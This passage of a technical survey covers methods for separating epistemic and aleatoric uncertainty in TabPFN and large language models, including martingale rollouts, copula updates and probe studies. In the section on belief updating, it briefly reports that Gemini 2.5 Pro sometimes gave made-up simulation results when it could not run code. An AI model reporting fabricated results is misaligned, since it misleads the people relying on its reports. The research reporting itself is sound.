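With 1,000 rows, the Vₙ intervals reach the target coverage everywhere. With 200 rows, the bands for all points at once are unreliable, and on the Poisson data they contain the truth with a frequency of only 0.48. Each cell has only 50 tables, so a coverage figure for all points can be off by about 0.07, but that is far too little to explain such low coverage.

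The bootstrap bands contained the true probability at all 100 points every time, but on the Linear and Dependent data their average width was 0.73 to 0.87. Since a probability can only lie between 0 and 1, bands this wide rule out few values. The Uₙ variant has better coverage than Vₙ on small tables (0.68 instead of 0.48 in the worst case), but its bands can also be too wide. On the Dependent data with 1,000 rows, its bands for all points have an average width of 1.08, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1.

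The Vₙ intervals also become too wide as the table grows, which is easier to see at a lower coverage target. With 1,000 rows, intervals meant to cover 80% of the time covered 96%, 93% and 84% on the three sources. The interval widths also cast some doubt on the assumed rate. If γ were 1, the 95% intervals should narrow by about 55% between 200 and 1,000 rows, but they narrowed by 36% on the Linear data and 24% on the Dependent data, and widened on the Poisson data.

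The good coverage in this test shows that the intervals are useful on several kinds of data, given enough rows. It doesn't prove that the method recovers TabPFN's implicit posterior, because a correct posterior has the right coverage on average over tables drawn from its own prior, but its coverage on any one source can be too high or too low.

### The copula method

Nagler and Rügamer also use rollouts, but TabPFN supplies only the starting prediction. They wanted to avoid running the network again for every simulated item, and they doubted that its successive predictions would satisfy the martingale property. Their method fixes a test point and samples a label from TabPFN's prediction there. It then moves a small share of the probability towards the sampled value, samples again from the updated distribution, and repeats. The update rule uses a function called a Gaussian copula to smooth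 a simpler rule that satisfies the martingale property exactly, and the smoothing preserves the property. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) introduced this family of methods.

The share moved at each step follows a fixed schedule that depends on the number of rows and features. With ten features, the schedule assumes slow learning, and five times as many rows narrow the intervals by only about a fifth. The method of Fortini and colleagues assumes they narrow by more than half, and the intervals the group obtained on the Linear and Dependent data narrowed by an amount between the two.

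A more basic limitation is that the data affect the update rule's split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty only through the starting prediction, and the schedule determines the rest. Two test points in the same table with the same starting prediction therefore get the same epistemic variance, even if one lies among hundreds of rows and the other in a gap in the data.

The intervals can still have good coverage on average. On eight real data sets, Nagler and Rügamer estimated the value that 90% of outcomes would fall below, using a fifth of the rows as context. Their 90% intervals had coverage between 0.79 and 0.99, compared with 0.57 to 0.90 for the bootstrap, and took a fraction of the time to compute. They attribute the bootstrap's poor results to the fact that it ignores systematic error in the estimates. Because the true values were unknown, the researchers used TabPFN's estimates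 from the remaining rows in their place. The test therefore could not detect any error common to both sets of estimates.

The collapse on Poisson data is harder to interpret. The intervals had almost no width, 0.01 with 500 rows. Fortini and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian copula. But they also tuned the amount of smoothing, whereas Nagler and Rügamer fix it close to the minimum. Nagler and Rügamer found that coverage falls severely with a less suitable schedule, so part of the failure may come from the smoothing settings.

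### Rollouts with TabPFN itself

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, use TabPFN at every step of the rollout. TabPFN predicts labels but not features, so they draw the features of each new row at random from the rows so far and take its label from TabPFN. After 500 new rows, they fit a simple linear or logistic model to the completed table. The spread of the model's coefficients across rollouts is the epistemic uncertainty about the whole population, such as about the average effect of income on spending, rather than about the prediction at a single point.

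The tests used 30 data sources, 19 of them real data sets, with 100 tables from each and a target coverage of 95%. Coverage was between 90% and 100% in all 16 regression cases. It was less reliable for classification, falling as low as 78%.

These results are surprising because TabPFN doesn't meet the usual conditions for rollouts. Ng and colleagues and Fortini and colleagues both credit Nagler and Rügamer with finding that it violates the martingale property. TabPFN ignores the order of the rows in its context, but the counterexample from Mittal and colleagues showed that this doesn't guarantee the property. Ng and colleagues also saw signs of small departures from a weaker condition. They argue that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that what matters is whether the recorded coefficients settle as the rollout gets longer. In most cases the coefficients settled by 500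 rows, and the slower ones took up to 1,000.

A rollout that settles has a well-defined result, but that result need not be a Bayesian posterior. If the predictions drift steadily in one direction first, the coefficients will settle around the wrong value. The coverage tests suggest that the drift was usually small compared with the spread.

### Regions far from the data

Fortini and colleagues also divide entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts for classification. They take the beta distribution with the mean and variance their method gives, and average the entropy of a coin flip over it. They test this on tables whose points form two interlocking crescents or three spirals. Where the classes overlap, the method sensibly labels most of the uncertainty aleatoric. Far from all the points, TabPFN gives every class about the same probability, so total uncertainty is high, and the method labels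 nearly all of it aleatoric.

This result follows from the formula. If the forecast far from the data starts at 50% and stays there as each row arrives, every Δₖ is zero, and so is the estimated epistemic variance. The result looks like a mistake because we would presumably learn a great deal from a few labeled points in the empty region.

Even a perfect Bayesian forecaster would produce this result in Young's example, where a hidden bit decides the answer to a question that the data never address. The forecast for that question stays at 50%, so the method would classify the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric when it is epistemic. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the scaled sum of future squared changes to converge to a positive value, and here that sum is zero.

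Whether the label is an error depends on which data could arrive next. Vₙ measures how far the forecast would still move if more rows came from the same source. If that source never produces points in a region, the forecast there would hardly move, so a low Vₙ is correct. But Vₙ is the wrong quantity for someone who can choose where to collect the next row. To test whether the uncertainty in the empty region is epistemic, one could add a hypothetical labeled row there and check TabPFN's forecast. A large change would mean that it is.

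The problem doesn't affect every region with little data. In a simple logistic regression, epistemic uncertainty was largest outside the range of the data. When Fortini and colleagues left a gap in the middle of the data, the intervals were clearly wider inside the gap for six of seven sources. In those cases, rows on either side still changed the forecast.

Fortini and colleagues suggest that low epistemic uncertainty far from the data could help a search that should stay close to known examples, such as a search for stable, non-toxic molecules. But it would also stop a search from exploring a new region where the best option might lie.

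## Tests on large language models

Large language models are first trained on the same log loss as the networks in earlier sections, but text doesn't meet several conditions of the ideal case. In particular, no one chose the prior, so there is no exact prediction to compare with the model's. Researchers can instead check whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other, or give it a small problem whose answer they can calculate.

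Text isn't exchangeable either. A model trained on human writing may not treat even a list of coin tosses in a prompt as exchangeable, because people who write such lists may invent the results or switch to another coin.

Authors also often have information that the model lacks. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two cities being the capital of a country. Someone who names a capital in ordinary text usually knows it, so once the model has written one of the cities, its training leads it to keep predicting that city. The model then assigns probability 1 to an answer that was sampled at random, which is the delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. A martingale test wouldn't detect this, because the forecast for each city rises to 1 half the time and falls to 0 the other half, so its average stays at 1/2.

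After training a chatbot to predict text, developers train it further with other objectives, such as rewards for good answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and answer A has a 70% chance of being correct and B a 30% chance. Always answering A earns 0.70 points on average, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.58. The reward therefore favors a model that always answers A, even though log loss would favor a 70–30 split.

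### Learning from a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits the first Bayesian explanation of this ability to Xie, Liang and colleagues, who gave it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Documents tend to stay coherent over long stretches, so in their account a model has to infer a hidden "concept" that runs through the whole document to predict its next word well. When the prompt is a list of examples, the model infers the concept they share in the same way, and this concept plays the role of θ.

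Transformers and recurrent networks trained on a small synthetic data set, generated to test the idea, both learned from examples in a prompt. The order of the examples affected the results, as it does in large language models. This effect is compatible with Bayesian inference about documents, where order matters, but not with Bayesian inference about exchangeable examples. The experiments did not determine whether models trained on real text update as Bayes' rule requires.

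### Checks of the martingale property

Falck and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving language models a list of data and letting them continue it many times. They made three checks:

- The average generated item should be the same at every position in the continuation.
- The change from one generated item to a later one should be uncorrelated with the item just before them.
- The spread between continuations should shrink at the Bayesian rate, roughly 1/√n, as the number n of items in the context grows.

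The first two checks follow from the martingale property, and the third concerns epistemic uncertainty. For each, they compared the language models with a standard Bayesian model sampled in the same way.

The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4, all released by 2023. The data were coin tosses, measurements with normally distributed noise, and short descriptions of patients. Half of the patients had a symptom, and the chance of disease was 70% with the symptom and 30% without it. The table gives the results of the first two checks.

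| Data | Items in context | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly consistent; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Measurements with mean −1 and variance 1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

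Long continuations are a harder test partly because errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so in 22% of 25-item continuations and 63% of 100-item continuations. Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short for this reason. On coins, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, may explain this order.

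The third check used a fair coin and short continuations. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, epistemic uncertainty shrank at less than the Bayesian rate, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that learning from a prompt is Bayesian. Their conclusion holds for Bayesian inference that treats the items as exchangeable, which is appropriate for these data. But a model could fail the checks and still do Bayesian inference under a different prior, such as one in which lists tend to change partway through.

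### Coin tosses and fading memory

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave small open models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read off the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model started out biased towards heads. Before instruction tuning, the models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Showing them example tosses worked better than stating the bias. Three examples improved the forecasts considerably, although some error remained even after 100. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

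To examine the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues used a sequence of 100 tosses in which the coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the forecasts with a version of Bayes' rule that gradually forgets. It keeps a count α for heads and β for tails, forecasts heads with probability α/(α + β), and after each toss replaces the counts with

α ← γα + 1 if heads, otherwise γα

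β ← γβ + 1 if tails, otherwise γβ.

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary rule for a beta prior. With a smaller γ, the total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ), so the forecast never uses more evidence than that many tosses would provide.

| Model | γ before instruction tuning | Tosses remembered | γ after | Tosses remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
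| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe these as local Bayesian updates and attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors. A memory of two tosses is very short for estimating a bias, although some forgetting makes sense when the coin can change, as it did here.

The forgetting rule also shows that forecasts can pass a martingale test even when they don't treat the tosses as exchangeable. Once the total count has leveled off, a forecast g becomes γg + (1 − γ) after a head and γg after a tail. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is g, so the martingale property holds exactly. But the tosses aren't exchangeable, because the rule gives recent ones more weight.

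Rollouts from such a model would be misleading. Each generated toss moves the forecast the same fraction of the way toward that toss's outcome, so the forecast eventually ends up at all heads or all tails. Suppose γ = 0.88 and the model's forecast is 50% after a long run of tosses of a fair coin. The variance of the forecast after 100 generated tosses would be 0.19, not far from the 0.25 of a trick coin, although the correct value is close to zero. The rollout method would count this variance as epistemic uncertainty about the coin, when it actually comes from the model forgetting earlier tosses.

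### Repeated answers to one question

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions, because people rarely ask language models to continue lists of coin tosses. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question many times in a row, adding each sampled answer to the model's context. Since there are only a few possible answers, they could read the model's exact probabilities at every step.

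In their illustration with Llama, the average forecast drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilized. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. To reduce the drift, they started the list with "seed" answers, sampled independently from the model's ordinary response to the question. They also fine-tuned the model so that its average forecast for the next answer matched its forecasts for answers several steps later.

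The table shows Llama's results on a test of common sense. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the stable forecast as the model's true belief. That is hard to reconcile with the second row, where the stable forecast reached without seeds was much less accurate than the model's first answer. Fine-tuning with five seeds improved calibration over ordinary answers on all three of their benchmarks, but coherence and calibration didn't always improve together (third row).

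Seeding may also remove the epistemic uncertainty that rollouts are supposed to measure. If a model assigns 50% probability to each of two answers, five independent samples will include both answers 94% of the time. Given a mixed list, the model will probably continue with a mixture. The rollouts then look like flips of a fair coin, even though a question with one unknown answer is more like the trick coin.

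### Belief updating with reasoning and tools

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their probabilities explicitly. They first used questions about future events to check whether these probabilities were coherent. For example, someone who assigns probabilities of 60% and 50% to two mutually exclusive outcomes would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return at most 1, which guarantees a loss. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios led to guaranteed losses for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

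They then tested how models update their beliefs in two settings. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, they compared each model's beliefs with the result of applying Bayes' rule to its own probabilities for each answer. This comparison tests only consistency, since those probabilities could be wrong. In the other setting, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from the results of experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the relevant distributions, so there was a correct posterior.

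Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested updated their probabilities badly in both settings. By the end, the probability they assigned to the right answer was more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian that also chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact Bayesian's performance. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

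A harder version of ProteinWorld had no formula for the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes reported made-up results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian's performance.

The ProteinWorld results with reasoning are strong evidence that language models can carry out Bayesian inference as an explicit calculation, and the models tested were not the strongest of 2026. The maximum-likelihood argument predicts a different ability, because it concerns a prior learned in training and the probabilities of a single next item. In ProteinWorld, the model reads the prior in its prompt and works out the answer over many steps. The poor results without reasoning are closer to a test of the argument, though the models still had to state numerical probabilities for an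 unfamiliar problem.

### Training on the answers of a Bayesian

Fine-tuning can make the single-step predictions more Bayesian. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, study a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and then sees which one the user preferred. Here, θ is the weights the user puts on departure time, duration, stops and price.

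One study compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one fine-tuned on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and the other on the flights users actually preferred. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model's agreement was close to the one third expected by chance. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model.

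The second result is compatible with the theory that training on users' actual choices should lead to the posterior predictive distribution, because the theory assumes ideal training. In practice, actual choices are a noisier signal than the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which depend only on the context. The two targets also differ. The Bayesian assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user, and this can be a flight that no user would choose, such as one that is a close second for every possible user.

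Tsvilodub and colleagues also used linear probes to look for beliefs about θ inside the models. In the middle layers, they could recover the Bayesian assistant's beliefs from both fine-tuned models, and more accurately from the one trained on Bayesian answers. They found no such signal in the original model, which makes their result more informative than that of Mikulik and colleagues, who could often decode untrained networks just as well as trained ones.

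To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers replaced part of the activations with ones typical of a different user preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on Bayesian answers scored 0.77 on this test, while the other scored 0.52, close to chance. Applying the exact calculation to the decoded beliefs raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant from 0.84 to 0.86 for the first model and from 0.69 to 0.78 for the second. The first model's remaining errors therefore come mostly from imprecise beliefs, while the second also fails to use some of what it encodes. The edits had to cover many positions and eight layers to have any effect, so the belief isn't stored in one place.

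### Splitting uncertainty by adding an example

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can help an assistant built on a language model decide how to respond. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assistant should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but look up the answer or defer to someone else when it lacks a fact. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces the two-way split with three sources: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model samples its output. Other methods keep the two-way split but define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the network's weights. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates this uncertainty from the model's gradients and finds that how well the estimate predicts wrong answers depends on the benchmark.

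Jayasekera and colleagues stay closer to the framework of the earlier sections. Their context c is a list of labeled examples, and they want the aleatoric part of the uncertainty about the label y of a new input x. They add one more input z to the context, let the model sample a label u for it, and measure the entropy that remains in the prediction for y. Averaged over u, this can't be lower than the true aleatoric part:

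E[H(y | x, c, z, u)] ≥ E[H(y | x, θ)].

One more labeled example can't reveal more about y than θ itself would, so the entropy of y that remains after conditioning on the example is an upper bound on the aleatoric part. The lowest result across several values of z gives the tightest bound, and subtracting it from the total entropy gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

For the trick coin, one hypothetical toss leaves no entropy, so the bound is exact. For a new coin from the uniform mint, one toss lowers the average entropy from 1 bit to only 0.918. The method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would therefore be 0.082 bits, while the true value is 0.279. Adding more examples would tighten the bound, but Jayasekera and colleagues use only one, to limit the search.

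The bound assumes that the model's predictions come from some Bayesian model with a latent θ. To bring a language model closer to meeting this assumption, the method averages the model's predictions over several orderings of the context. It also discards any z that changes the average forecast for y by more than a set amount, which is a form of martingale check.

These precautions don't rule out copying. Suppose a model has seen many flips of a fair coin and correctly forecasts 50% heads, but tends to repeat whatever the added example shows, so that its forecast moves to 90% after heads and 10% after tails. The average is still 50%, so the example passes the filter. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, and the method reports the difference, 0.531 bits, as epistemic uncertainty that doesn't exist. The lower bound fails here because the model isn't Bayesian. Jayasekera and colleagues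 acknowledge that their filter is necessary but not sufficient.

With Qwen 2.5 14B, the estimates were sensible on simple synthetic data. Epistemic uncertainty was larger far from the examples and fell as the researchers added more, while aleatoric uncertainty was highest at the boundary between classes. The researchers also used the estimates to guide exploration in a bandit problem with five options. Using epistemic variance instead of total variance lowered the average regret in four of six settings and the regret of the worst 30% of runs in all six.

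A test on real questions compared how well epistemic and total uncertainty can be used to recognize questions from a different data set than the examples in the prompt. Epistemic uncertainty did better for four of six pairs of data sets, but it did worse than guessing for three of the six.

### A larger model as the reference

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary text and needs no list of examples. It contrasts "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A small model may be uncertain after both, but only its uncertainty after the first is due to ignorance.

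To label such cases, they run a larger model on the same text. When the small model is uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word), they call its uncertainty epistemic if the larger model is almost certain and aleatoric if the larger model is also uncertain. They then train a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

The small model was LLaMA 7B, the larger ones had 30 and 65 billion parameters, and the text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the small model's entropy was always between 2 and 3 bits, so it barely helped distinguish epistemic from aleatoric tokens. The probe ranked an epistemic token above an aleatoric one 94% of the time with the 30B model as reference and 93% with the 65B model, compared with 54% for the small model's entropy alone. Without further training, the same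 probes scored between 79% and 88% on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and a question-and-answer site.

These figures come from a simplified task that leaves out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately certain. Including those tokens lowered the probe's accuracy for the 65B reference from the high 80s to about 75%.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need the larger model. They completed the prompt with one of the small model's guesses, placed this text before the original prompt as if it were a separate document, and checked whether the model repeated the guess. The model should repeat it if it is uncertain because it lacks a fact, but not if it is uncertain because many continuations are possible. This resembles the pair predictions of Johnson and colleagues but doesn't require training on pairs. The method scored about 70% with LLaMA 7B and close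 to chance with another family of models, Pythia. It also stopped working for LLaMA when they removed the marker between the two documents.

The labels rely on the larger model's confidence to determine what can be known, so they wrongly count uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned as aleatoric. A larger model that had memorized the text would be confident even about arbitrary word choices, and uncertainty about them would be labeled epistemic. The researchers therefore used text from outside the training data. A larger model that was confident but wrong would also produce the label "epistemic", although its answer wouldn't help.

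"Epistemic" also has a different meaning in these labels than in the work of Jayasekera and colleagues. The location of Vänern is the same in every document, so a model learns it through longer training or more capacity, not by inferring a new θ from each context. For a new coin from the uniform mint, even a perfect larger model would forecast 50%, so this method would label all the uncertainty aleatoric. Yet 0.279 bits of it are epistemic and would be removed by more tosses of that coin.
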